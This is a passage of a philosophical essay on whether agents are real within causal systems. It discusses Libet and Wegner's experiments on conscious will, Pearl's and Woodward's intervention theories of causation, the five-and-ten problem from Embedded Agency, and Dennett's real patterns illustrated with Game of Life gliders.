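The timing experiments are about what causes a movement, while *Apparent Mental Causation* (Wegner and Wheatley, 1999) examines why people feel that they cause their movements. Wegner and Wheatley argue that the feeling is an inference. We feel that we willed an action if a thought of it came just before, if the thought fitted the action, and if nothing else seemed to cause it. In their example, you look at a tree on a windless day and think that a certain branch is about to move. It does, and later the same thing happens again. You would soon feel that you were moving the branch, and Wegner and Wheatley think we come to feel that we move our own arms and legs in the same way.

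In a test of this, 51 students each sat across a small table from an accomplice of the experimenters who posed as another participant. Both put their fingertips on a board on top of a computer mouse and together moved a cursor over a picture of about fifty small toys. About every half minute they stopped, and the student rated how far he or she had intended the stop, from 0 to 100 per cent. The student heard occasional words through headphones, such as "swan". The accomplice heard secret instructions, and on four trials forced the cursor to stop on the toy named in the student's headphones.

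Students felt they had intended these forced stops more when they heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than when they heard it thirty seconds before or one second after. Their intention ratings averaged 52 per cent for forced stops and 56 per cent for stops they were free to make themselves.

The data are patchy, because the accomplice often failed to force the stop, and each interval has only 27 to 40 usable ratings. When two people are pushing the same board, it is also hard for anyone to tell who is doing what. A rating of 56 per cent suggests that the students weren't sure even about their own stops. The experiment does show that the feeling of having done something can be wrong, but this doesn't mean that nobody ever does anything, just as mistakes of eyesight don't mean that nobody ever sees anything.

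Wegner and Wheatley also describe the opposite mistake, in which people credit someone else with their own actions. Wegner and Fuller asked students to answer easy questions by pressing "yes" or "no" on behalf of an accomplice, whose fingers lay on top of theirs. The accomplice could not hear the questions. The students answered 87 per cent of them correctly but gave the accomplice 37 per cent of the credit.

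### The case that the agent is an error

The timing results lead to the error view if a person governs a movement only by consciously starting it. Brain activity seems to start the movement before the person wants to move, and a cause can't come after its effect. *Volition and the Brain* (2018) attributes the second premise to Libet's team. So the person does not seem to govern the movement. In the radical version that *Progress and ongoing conceptual challenges "on the way to integrative human neuroscience"* (2026) describes, the conscious self at most confirms what the brain has already determined.

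Wegner's theory then explains why we don't notice. Unconscious processes produce the thought of moving, and other unconscious processes produce the movement. The thought comes before the movement, as a falling barometer comes before a storm, and we mistake it for the cause. In a later summary, Wegner describes the experience of will as a sign that we think we have caused an action, not as evidence of how the action came about.

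The general argument against the agent doesn't depend on timing. Psychologists explain what people do by genes, neurons, habits and social pressures, and Wegner and Wheatley take their science to suggest that "all behavior can be ascribed to mechanisms that transcend human agency". On this view, once we know what every component does, nothing is left for an agent to do. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger applies similar reasoning to the self in *Being No One* (2003). He holds that there are no selves, only a model of a self that the brain builds and does not recognise as a model. The biologist Robert Sapolsky argues in *Determined* (2023) that disputes about Libet's timings miss the point. Even if the intention caused the movement, we should ask where the intention came from, and his answer is hormones, upbringing, genes and culture, none of which the person chose.

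### Random fluctuations that look like a plan

Libet's interpretation depends on the readiness potential being a preparation for movement. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (2012), Schurger, Sitta and Dehaene proposed instead that activity in the motor system drifts up and down at random, and that a movement occurs when it happens to cross a threshold. Researchers who look only at the seconds before movements would then be selecting the stretches in which the activity happened to climb. Similarly, if someone filmed a dog wandering about a garden and kept only the ten seconds before each time it touched the fence, the clips would on average show the dog steadily approaching the fence, even if it was never heading there.

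Their model is a leaky stochastic accumulator, a running total that gains from a steady input and from noise, and also leaks. In each short step of time Δt, the activity x changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a weak, constant push that comes from the person having agreed to move at some point. The term kx is the leak, which pulls the activity x down more strongly the higher it gets. ξ is a fresh random number at each step, and c sets the size of the noise. Without noise, x would level off at I/k. If the threshold is higher than that, the push alone never produces a movement, and the person moves only when a random rise carries x over the threshold.

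Schurger and colleagues fitted the model's parameters to how long people waited before moving in Libet's task. With the same parameters, the model reproduced the shape of the early readiness potential almost exactly (r² = 0.96). They also tested a new prediction by interrupting people with clicks at unpredictable moments and asking them to press a button at once. If the activity fluctuates all the time, the quickest responses should come when it is already near the threshold. The voltage was indeed more negative before the fastest third of responses than before the slowest third. This difference appeared well before the click, and because the timing was unpredictable, it couldn't have come from preparing to respond.

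In this model the brain commits to moving only when the activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. People report the wish to move at roughly the same time, so the unconscious head start largely disappears. Libet's team considered a similar idea in 1983 and answered that something must still push the random process towards the threshold at the moment the potential begins. Schurger would reply that nothing special happens at that moment, because the potential's apparent beginning comes from lining up and averaging the recordings.

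Noise may not be the whole explanation, though. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) compared movements that people chose to make with the same movements made on instruction. Brain activity became more uniform from trial to trial before the chosen movements. The accumulator model could reproduce this if the researchers also assumed that the noise systematically decreases before the movement, which looks like some kind of preparation.

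Recent work hasn't settled the matter. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, report that the early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. This result is consistent both with the view that the early rise isn't preparation and with Libet's view that preparation begins unconsciously. In another experiment on Libet's task, Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, found no effect of moderate changes in bodily feedback. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* (2026), which defends the error view, grants that the readiness potential may not mark the true beginning of a movement. It relies instead on the predictions made 7 to 10 seconds ahead, which were about 60 per cent accurate.

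Schurger's model does not by itself give the agent anything to do. If noise fixes the moment of the movement, the student seems to settle it no more than Ralph would by throwing dice. But Libet had asked the students to leave the moment open. According to *The performance of mind* (2026), they had consciously decided to move the finger before the potential began, and only their awareness of the exact timing came late. Similarly, someone at the edge of a cold lake may decide to jump and then wait until he finds himself jumping. He still chose to jump, even though he didn't choose the instant. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025) develops this into a general view, on which freedom is a process that extends over time and cannot be seen in any single moment.

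### Choices with something at stake

Bending a wrist for no reason is an odd example of governing anything. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz et al., 2019) compared such arbitrary choices with deliberate ones. Its 18 participants saw the names of two charities at a time. In some blocks they chose which one should receive $1,000, and in others each charity got $500 whatever they pressed. The screens and the movements were the same in both conditions.

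Participants took about 2.3 seconds over the deliberate choices and 1 second over the arbitrary ones. Their choices agreed with their earlier ratings 91 per cent of the time when the money depended on the choice, against 52 per cent when it didn't. A clear readiness potential came before the arbitrary choices, but the researchers found none that differed significantly from zero before the deliberate ones.

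Failing to find a potential does not show that it is absent, so Maoz and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, a value well below 1 favours absence. Their first values for the deliberate choices were 0.47 and 0.97, which are inconclusive. A different baseline gave 0.33, which is moderate evidence of absence. The best evidence comes from the slope of the voltage over the last second, which does not depend on the baseline. It gave 0.09 for hard choices and 0.31 for easy ones.

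So Libet's result probably doesn't carry over to choices that people make for reasons. But those choices may well begin with some other kind of unconscious brain activity, and a sceptic like Sapolsky would be surprised if they didn't.

### Must an agent come before the brain?

The timing argument assumes that an agent would be a separate event that comes before the brain's activity, which is very close to the outside agent that the dilemma's fourth premise rules out. Someone who assumes this could have been satisfied only if Libet had found the wish half a second before any change in the brain. That result would have been astonishing, because a conscious event with no physical basis would have set the neurons going. Most philosophers who believe in agents don't believe in agents of this kind. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* explains that causal theories of action allow that intentions may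 reduce to physical states or supervene on them and still cause what we do. On such a view, a wish has causes in the brain, so we should expect some brain activity to come before it.

Practical Ethics' *Who's this 'we', Dr Soon?* (2008) raises the same issue about the scanner study. Perhaps we do not make the choice if "we" means our conscious selves. But if "we" means the whole system of mind, brain and body, the activity at the front of the brain is part of us, and an early signal there is an early stage of our making the choice.

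This reply doesn't refute Wegner's theory. Even if the wish is itself a brain event, it could still be like the barometer, a by-product of whatever moves the hand. We can't settle this from the order of events, because the wish comes before the movement either way. We would have to change the wish without changing the earlier brain activity, and neither Libet nor Soon did that.

The general argument from components has a different weakness, because it would also rule out neurons as causes. Once we know what every ion in a neuron does, nothing seems to be left for the neuron to do. Yet defenders of the error view accept that neurons, habits and unconscious inferences cause our behaviour. They need a reason for accepting these causes that wouldn't also justify accepting the man who reaches for his cup as a cause.

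### The knee-jerk and the kick

A doctor taps a patient below the knee, and the patient's leg kicks out. That afternoon the patient kicks a ball to his daughter. Neurons cause both movements, so if we can say only that his neurons did it, we can't describe a difference that everybody recognises.

*Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) lists four features that together help make an action voluntary. The person is conscious of it, it is spontaneous or new, nothing outside immediately triggers it, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. The knee-jerk has hardly any of these. Libet's wrist movement has the first three, but his instructions removed nearly all of the fourth. A screen prompts the charity choice, but that choice depends heavily on reasons. By choosing an act as free as possible from outside triggers, Libet left out most of what people use their control for.

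Someone who holds the error view can still draw the distinction. In a footnote, Wegner and Wheatley define voluntary action as behaviour that can start or stop in response to instruction or reward. The patient would hold back his kick if his daughter shouted "Wait!", but a shout wouldn't stop the knee reflex. This is a good definition, and it doesn't mention an agent. But it covers much of what we ordinarily mean when we say that the man controls one kick and not the other, so someone who accepts it keeps a large part of agency while giving up the word. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias (2002) makes a related complaint about Wegner, who calls conscious will an illusion but still gives it an important place in our moral lives. Nahmias doesn't think Wegner can hold both positions, because the theory, if true, would threaten our view of ourselves as free and responsible.

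Sapolsky could accept the distinction but say it doesn't matter, because the man didn't choose to have a brain that responds to his daughter. That may be a reason to give people less praise and blame. But the man didn't choose his spinal cord either, so the lack of choice can't be what makes the two kicks different.

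## A hand, a light ray and an eye: where interventions come from

We can test whether a barometer causes storms by turning its needle by hand and seeing whether the weather changes. The timing experiments never did this with a wish. An intervention sets a variable to a value in a way that cuts it off from its usual causes, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl built a mathematical theory of cause and effect around it. The theory matters for the dilemma because we can ask where an intervention, such as the hand turning the needle, comes from.

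Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, explains the idea with a circuit that has two parts. One doubles its input X, and the other adds 1 to the result:

Y = 2X

Z = Y + 1

Suppose X is 3, so Y is 6 and Z is 7. Now someone forces Y to be 0, perhaps by grounding a wire. The doubler no longer controls Y, so we replace the first equation with Y = 0 and solve again. Z becomes 1, while X is still 3. If we had only observed that Y was 0, we would have kept the first equation and concluded that X was 0.

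Pearl calls the deletion "surgery" and uses it to define causation. Y causes Z if the solution for Z depends on the value we put in for Y after removing Y's equation. By this test, Y causes Z but does not cause X.

We can't tell from the algebra alone which equation to remove. We could rewrite the pair as X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1, and the same numbers would satisfy it. But if we read the new pair as a circuit, Z drives Y and Y drives X. Setting Y to 0 now means deleting Y = Z − 1, so X becomes 0 and Z can be anything. We could also scramble the equations into 2X − 2Y + Z = 1 and 2X + 2Y − 3Z = −3 without changing the solutions. Neither of these is the equation for Y, so we don't know which to delete and can't work out what setting Y would do.

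The missing information is that the doubler and the adder are separate mechanisms, and that someone can tamper with one without touching the other. Without this kind of information, a computer makes silly mistakes. In one of Pearl's examples, a programmer tells the computer that if the grass is wet, then it rained, and that if we break a certain bottle, the grass will get wet. The computer concludes that if we break the bottle, then it rained.

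### Cutting Descartes' drawing in two places

Neither equation describes anyone grounding a wire. The person who does that is outside the circuit. If governing a system means intervening on it, then the agent again seems to have to be outside it.

Pearl explains where interventions come from with a drawing by Descartes of a hand, an eye and the light passing between them. The whole system, he says, is just particles and photons obeying Schrödinger's equation, which is symmetric and gives no direction of cause and effect. But if we study only the part of the drawing with the object in it, the hand comes in from outside, and its motion makes the light ray change angle. If we study only the part with the brain, the light ray comes in from outside and makes the hand move. Pearl concludes that the direction of causation depends on how we carve up the universe, which is the choice of variables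 and boundaries called the frame. If the frame includes the whole universe, nobody is outside it to intervene. Then "the manipulator and the manipulated lose their distinction", and causation disappears along with interventions.

This concedes a good deal to Bertrand Russell. Russell (1912) wrote that physics stopped looking for causes because "there are no such things". He said the law of causality survives, like the monarchy, because people wrongly suppose that it does no harm. He also said the word "cause" never occurs in gravitational astronomy, his example of an advanced science (quoted in Lipkind, 1979, *Russell on the Notion of Cause*).

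Pearl reconstructs the argument with Newton's law f = ma. Any two of the three quantities determine the third, and the equation treats them alike. Yet we say that force causes acceleration, never that acceleration causes force. Pearl answers that "A causes B" and "B causes A" correspond to different surgeries, one on the equation for A and one on the equation for B, so the symmetry of the original equations doesn't matter. He imagines Russell objecting that there is only one world, which all the equations of physics describe together. Pearl agrees, but replies that scientists rarely study all of it.

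On this view, the woman who opens the window intervenes on the room as long as our frame leaves her out, much as a person pushing a piston counts as an agent in Rovelli's description of a gas. Once we include her, she is a component of the system, like the latch. A sceptic will say that we should believe the frame that includes everything.

However, Descartes' drawing is weaker evidence than it looks. The hand moves the ray, and a fraction of a second later the ray moves the hand. If we treat the hand's earlier and later positions as separate variables, both arrows fit into a single causal network without reversing either one. Cutting the drawing only determines which arrow we are looking at.

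The claim about the whole universe doesn't depend on the drawing, and philosophers disagree about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Reutlinger objects that we can imagine the universe in a different state at noon and use the laws of physics to work out its state at one o'clock. In the encyclopedia's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, the philosopher James Woodward reports Christopher Hitchcock's reply that we could also run the calculation backwards to eleven o'clock, but nobody would infer that the state at noon causes the state at eleven. So an intervention has to be more than plugging a number into an equation, and it is hard to see what could intervene on everything at once. This is a problem for treating the state of the entire universe as a cause, but one part of the universe, such as a woman, might still intervene on another,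 such as a window.

### Interventions with nobody intervening

Woodward, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, defines an intervention without mentioning people. Suppose we want to know whether X causes Y. Something, call it I, is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

1. I alone determines the value of X and overrides X's usual causes.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
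3. Nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

A doctor who hands out a useless pill may break condition 2, because being given any pill can make patients feel better. Condition 3 rules out an experimenter who checks the air pressure and then sets a barometer's needle to match. The needle would still predict storms without causing them. The experimenter may have acted completely freely, so acting freely isn't enough to make an act an intervention. It isn't necessary either, since a falling branch that jams the needle can meet all four conditions. Scientists look for natural experiments of this kind when they can't run their own.

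An intervention can therefore be one more variable in a larger network. Suppose we add a technician to Pearl's circuit. When she leaves the wire alone, Y = 2X, and when she grounds it, Y = 0. This longer rule always holds, so we never have to delete it. Grounding the wire looked like surgery when we modeled only the circuit, but it is ordinary causation in the larger network. The technician intervenes on the circuit while being part of the system that contains them both. If this is right, an agent doesn't have to be outside nature to intervene on something in it.

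Condition 3 is harder to meet. The technician's decision and the other influences on the circuit may well share causes if we trace them back far enough. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients choose their own treatment, since a patient's income may affect both the choice and the recovery. Assigning treatments by coin toss breaks the link, but as Pearl notes, this relies on our assumption that nothing we can measure about the patients affects the coin. That assumption is very safe, though it may not satisfy someone who wants perfect independence in a deterministic universe. Condition 4 also makes it hard to intervene on a wish without disturbing the neurons it supervenes on, and the same is true of all higher-level causes.

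More surprisingly, ordinary actions often aren't interventions. The woman opened the window because the air was stale, and the staleness also affects how fresh the air will be in ten minutes, whether or not she gets up. So her decision fails condition 3. The more closely she responds to the state of the room, the less her behaviour resembles a clean experiment on it. The falling branch, by contrast, intervenes on the barometer without governing anything. Woodward's definition helps explain what the woman relies on, that opening a window freshens the air, but we can't define an agent as something that intervenes.

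### Starting from the agent

In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed explaining causation in terms of agency instead. On their theory, an event A is a cause of a separate event B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B. This would reverse the dilemma, because we would need the idea of an agent before we could draw a causal network.

The obvious objection is that "bringing about" is just another way of saying "causing". *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (Price 2014) gives two replies. The original one compares causes with colours. We can teach a child what it is for something to look red by pointing at tomatoes, without first defining redness. Similarly, all of us from an early age do one thing and thereby achieve another, so we can learn from experience what bringing something about is, without already having the concept of a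 cause. Price uses "experience" in the sense of an advertisement for an experienced teacher, to mean something people get by doing things and can't get by watching others do them.

He now prefers to say that his aim was always to explain why creatures like us came to talk about causes, not to say what causation is. That explanation requires our ancestors to have been agents, but not to have thought of themselves as agents, and a theorist can harmlessly describe what they did in causal terms.

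Both replies answer the charge that nobody could learn the concept, but Price admits that neither would satisfy someone who asks what a world must contain for causation to exist in it. Agency is itself a kind of causation, so answering "agents" would be circular. The dilemma is closer to the second question. We wanted to know how a being made of components could govern some of them, and a theory about the origin of our causal talk assumes that such beings exist.

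Woodward's definition is circular too, since all four conditions mention causes. He accepts this but argues that the circle is harmless, because testing whether X causes Y requires knowing some causal facts about the intervention, but not whether X causes Y. Gijsbers and de Bruin (2014), in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, reply that this leaves unexplained how anyone could acquire a first piece of causal knowledge. They derive Woodward's notion from a more primitive notion of agency, which seems a sensible way to combine the two approaches. A baby who kicks the side of a cot and sees a toy shake can start from her own action, without having checked the four conditions.

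Appealing to agency is less helpful for explaining causes that are out of our reach. Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, and nobody can move continental plates. Menzies and Price answered that the earthquake resembles situations people can control, such as seismologists' simulations, in respects that are not themselves causal. Woodward points out that small models often mislead, because some processes matter only on a large scale. A good model of an earthquake must have the same causes at work, so the resemblance has to be causal. The 2018 paper *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* likewise argues that agency can't account for everything we say about causes.

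Price still maintains that causation depends partly on one's point of view, and he compares it with being a foreigner. Foreigners are real, but the people across the border use the same word for us. Similarly, he argues, agents in a region of the universe where time seemed to run the other way would disagree with us about which events are causes and which are effects. He and Woodward agree that this doesn't mean there were no causes before there were people, just as sunsets weren't colourless before there were eyes.

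### Predicting one's own choice

Price also describes how the world looks to someone making a decision. She treats some matters as open to her choice and everything else as fixed, including whatever she knows or could find out before choosing. So, in Price's words, "Control trumps a claim to knowledge", and she can't treat her own choice as something she already knows.

He takes the idea from Frank Ramsey. In *General Propositions and Causality*, a 1929 manuscript, Ramsey distinguished the past from the future by saying that we can know about the past without knowing our present intentions. What I do now can be a sign to other people of what happened earlier, but to me it affects only the probability of the future and is "an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". This claim is limited to the agent's own point of view. *Epilogue: Ramsey's Ubiquitous Pragmatism* notes that Ramsey said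 he was offering a psychological analysis of causal judgements, not a metaphysics of causation.

A standard puzzle illustrates what he meant. Suppose, unrealistically, that smoking is harmless, but that some people have a genetic lesion that makes them more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. A doctor who sees Anna light a cigarette should think it a little more likely that she has the lesion. But Anna would be foolish to give up smoking for that reason if she enjoys it, because her choice can't change whether she was born with the lesion. In deciding, she should ignore the arrow from the lesion to her smoking, which amounts to performing Pearl's surgery on herself.

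Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, puts somebody like Anna back into the network. He adds one variable, M, for her own model of the world and another, D, for the decision theory she follows. If D is causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best expected effects, and her model has the value m, then her act A is

A := argmax E(U(a); m)

The right-hand side is the act a with the highest expected utility U according to her model when an intervention sets her act to a. But the intervention removes the act's causes only in her model. In the real network, her act still has all its usual causes, including her model. So a component of a system can deliberate as if it were intervening from outside without anything being outside. This is a good answer to the worry that an agent must be exempt from causes to deliberate, provided she can find her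 own act in her model.

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi go further than Ramsey and hold that, while you are deliberating, you should not assign any probability to what you will choose. Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) argues for this from betting. Suppose you prefer red wine to white, and someone offers you a ticket that pays a dollar if you order the red. You should be willing to pay anything up to a dollar for it, because you can order the red and collect. If your probability for an event is the fair price of such a ticket, you must be certain that you'll order the red. But then the white is no longer a serious possibility, and you have nothing to deliberate about. Levi concludes that you should not have had a probability for either wine.

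Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, criticizes this argument. He objects, among other things, that we ought to consider the bet on its own and not in combination with the choice of wine. Levi replies that a person who can only accept or refuse the bet is no longer deliberating about the wine. This seems right, but it makes the price of the ticket look like a poor measure of belief. Hájek gives an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He is almost certain that he will fall asleep tonight, but if somebody offered him a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it, and his confidence would drop. A bet on your own choice interferes with that choice in much the same way.

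Hájek also describes cases in which the ban looks strange. In one, you are torn between jobs at two universities, and one raises its offer by $10,000. Surely you are now more likely to take that job, even though you haven't finished deliberating. In another, you are choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and you know that your wife will be worried if and only if you go to Iraq. If you can't have a probability for going to Iraq, you can't have one for her being worried either.

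Levi's considered view is that such probabilities are a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, not that they are incoherent. Spohn had argued similarly that we choose the act we like best, however probable it is. This is true of one step in deciding: when you work out what would follow from ordering the red, it doesn't matter how likely you are to order it, just as the usual causes of Y don't matter once somebody has grounded the wire. But you can ignore a probability for one purpose and still have it. Brian Skyrms models deliberation as the repeated revision of such probabilities. The agent starts undecided, raises the probability of each option that looks better than the current mixture, and continues until one option is almost certain.

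A person who only predicts what he will do is still making a mistake. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend with a windfall who agrees that he has better uses for the money but says he will gamble it away. He explains that he is only forecasting this, not recommending it, and that anyone who knows him would say the same. His forecast may be excellent, but he is wrong to treat it as settling a question that he still has to decide. If he took the forecast as a reason to hand the money to his sister before the weekend, he would be using his self-knowledge as an agent should.

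*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) presents a more modest thesis, that we can't always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she doesn't choose at random. A case in Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) helps explain why. Suppose someone resolves to do the opposite of whatever anyone predicts to her face. No predictor can then be reliable and also tell her the prediction, because the announced prediction becomes one of the causes of what she does. But a predictor who kept quiet could be right every time, so she is still part of the causal network.

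### The five-dollar bill and the ten

Demski and Garrabrant's survey is about agents that are part of the environment they act on. They contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Alexei sees the game through a screen, acts on it through a controller, and never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Emmy is made of the same kinds of parts as her world, and the action she chooses is just another fact about it. Since she will take only one action, it isn't clear what it means to say that the others would have been worse.

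Their simplest example is a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, by an agent that cares only about money. The agent and its world are two short programs, each with access to the other's code. The world program U returns 10 if the agent program A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5. The agent program works as follows:

1. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y".
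2. If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it returns 5.
3. If it has found none after a long search, it returns 10.

If the search is long enough, it always returns 5, although we would expect it to return 10, since taking the five is not worth more.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. With □ for "it is provable that", this is

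□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". Suppose P is provable. Then the agent program will eventually find a proof, and because 5 is greater than 0, it will return 5. The world program will also return 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because A is not 10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent program can prove all this about itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. It finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

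Everything the program has proved is true. The statement "if it takes the ten dollars, it gets nothing" is true only because it doesn't take them. More thinking won't help, because the conclusion makes itself true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, published in 2024, argues that the theorem also makes standard logics of knowledge and belief, on which most models of agency rely, inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning. The paper offers two replacements. But consistency alone wouldn't help here, because the program's reasoning can be consistent and still cost it five dollars.

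An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem. To evaluate taking the ten, it calculates the probability of each outcome given that it takes the ten, which means dividing by the probability that it does. If it already knows that it won't, it has to divide zero by zero. This seems to support Levi, but avoiding certainty doesn't fully solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly, because it would be insane in those cases, so it turns left even if the road on the right is better.

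One remedy is to make the agent try each option occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns what happens. This often works, but the results of doing something unexpectedly may differ from the results of being the kind of agent that does it. For example, a security guard who steals once on a random impulse might get away with it, but an applicant won't get the job if the interviewer can see that he steals as a matter of policy.

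Pearl's surgery would solve the original problem. We delete the code that computes A, write A = 10 in its place, and see that U returns 10. But we can do this only because the puzzle came to us as two separate, labeled programs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that dividing the universe into an agent and the rest, with a hole where the agent goes, is already "most of the work". Emmy has to make that division from inside the universe. She is like someone who has the scrambled equations and can derive every true statement about X, Y and Z, but still doesn't know which equation to delete. Tests that look for agents in a causal graph are meant to make the division from outside, using experiments that Emmy can't easily perform on herself. And if a second robot is running the same code as Emmy, it isn't obvious whether she should imagine changing only her own action or both robots' actions.

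People rarely have this trouble. A woman who knows she is going to take the ten may find it absurd to imagine taking the five, and think she would have to be blind to do it. She still sees that taking the five would leave her with less money, and she takes the ten. In 2019 Demski and Garrabrant thought that nobody yet knew how to write down what she was doing.

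## A glider in the Game of Life: the agent as a pattern

Emmy has trouble picking herself out of her world because she is inside it and made of the same parts. The Game of Life, a toy universe that the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, lets us look at her problem from outside. We can see every component and we know the single law they follow, so if the Game of Life contains agents, we ought to be able to say what they are.

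The universe is an endless grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. Time moves in steps. At every step, each cell counts how many of its eight neighbours are on:

- If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step, whatever it was before.
- Otherwise the cell is off at the next step.

All the cells change together, and nothing else ever happens. The starting arrangement and the rule settle the whole future.

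A glider is a pattern with five cells on. These are its first four steps, with # for a cell that is on:

```
Start      Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the top cell and the cell at the left end of the row of three each have only one neighbour on, so they go off. Two cells that are off each have exactly three neighbours on, so they come on. Each later step also turns two cells off and two on. After the fourth step the original shape is back, one cell further down and one further right.

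In one sense, nothing has moved. *The Existence of Software* compares the cells to light bulbs that blink on and off in place, and attributes the motion to a higher-level object. Only one of the five cells that are on after four steps was on at the start, and none of the five that are on after eight steps was.

Gliders aren't part of the rule, but knowing about them can save a lot of work. Suppose we want to know where a lone glider will be after 4,000 steps. Applying the rule means checking about 25 cells at every step, or 100,000 small calculations in total. Someone who tracks gliders can divide 4,000 by four and answer that the glider will be 1,000 cells further down and 1,000 further right. This method is riskier, because stray live cells in the glider's path could break it up.

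### When is a pattern real?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Real Patterns* (1991), used savings of this kind to say when a pattern is real. He printed six frames of 900 dots each, all made by the same program. The program printed rows that alternated ten black dots with ten white dots, forming five black bars, and then added random noise. The amount of noise ranged from a little to a lot, and in the last frame it wiped out the bars completely.

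Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the frame is regular except for a few dots, a description such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88, ..." is much shorter. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Random data has no shorter description, so it has no pattern.

How much noise a pattern can contain before it is lost depends on how efficiently we describe the exceptions. It takes about ten bits to identify one dot out of 900, so a plain list of exceptions saves nothing once there are about ninety of them. With 25 per cent noise, the best possible code would need about 730 bits, still fewer than 900. With 50 per cent noise, no code saves anything, and the pattern of bars no longer exists.

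We often don't want an exact copy anyway. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects to be wrong quite often. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to calculate much more. Brown might call Jones's pattern an illusion. Jones can reply that he is getting rich by betting on it, which he wouldn't be if it weren't there. Dennett thinks both patterns are real. Scientists also accept some error in return for easier calculations when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

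### A chess player made of cells

Larger patterns in the Game of Life have their own regularities. An "eater" can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. A "glider gun", according to *Implementation of Logical Functions in the Game of Life*, produces a new glider every 30 steps. With enough parts like these, one could in principle build a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing version would need about ten trillion cells. On a screen with cells a millimetre wide, it would be three kilometres across.

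Since this machine can run any program, it can play chess against itself. Dennett describes three ways to predict what it will do:

- We can apply the rule to every cell. He calls this the physical stance. It never fails, but it means following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.
- We can treat the galaxy as a computer and work out what its program will do next. This is the design stance.
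- We can treat it as a chess player that knows where the pieces are and wants to win, and ask what its best move is. This is the intentional stance. It predicts a system by working out what beliefs and goals the system ought to have, and assuming that it will act rationally on them.

The third method can go wrong if the program plays badly or debris drifts into the machine. Dennett says elsewhere in the article that the intentional stance can usually rule out only about 90 per cent of the legal moves in chess. But that narrows thirty legal moves to three, and we can do it in our heads.

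We save about as much effort when we predict each other. If you throw a brick at someone, you can be fairly sure that he will duck. You would never predict this by tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from his eyes to his muscles. Dennett concludes that beliefs and desires are patterns in what people do and are disposed to do, and that they are real in the same way as the bars in his frames.

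Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if we could also find them as sentence-like structures in the brain. Dennett answers that a system can follow a sensible rule without containing a copy of it, as birds' wings conform to aerodynamics without containing any formulas. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a much better pattern, after which we would give up talk of beliefs, as the error view recommends. Dennett grants that a full description of the neurons would predict more, but it would take so much work to use that it might hardly improve on listing everything, and few people would want to switch.

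### Finding the glider's edges

Dennett doesn't give a method for finding patterns in a causal network. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, propose treating an agent as a pattern spread over space and time. They give three reasons why the obvious alternative, drawing a line round some of the components and calling them the agent, fails for living things. A bacterium exchanges its molecules with its surroundings, so the original molecules end up scattered through the water. It also moves, so we can't follow a fixed region of space. And if history had gone differently, it might have been somewhere else, or never have existed. In the Game of Life, treating an agent as a pattern means specifying which cells are on or off at which steps, and the cells can be different ones at each step.

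That still leaves far too many candidates. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2017), in *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks*, narrow them down with the idea that the parts of a thing belong together if each part makes the others more likely. Half a soap bubble makes the other half likely, but it tells us nothing about a rock on the ground. To test a pattern, we divide it into parts and calculate

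log₂ [ p(whole) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × ...) ]

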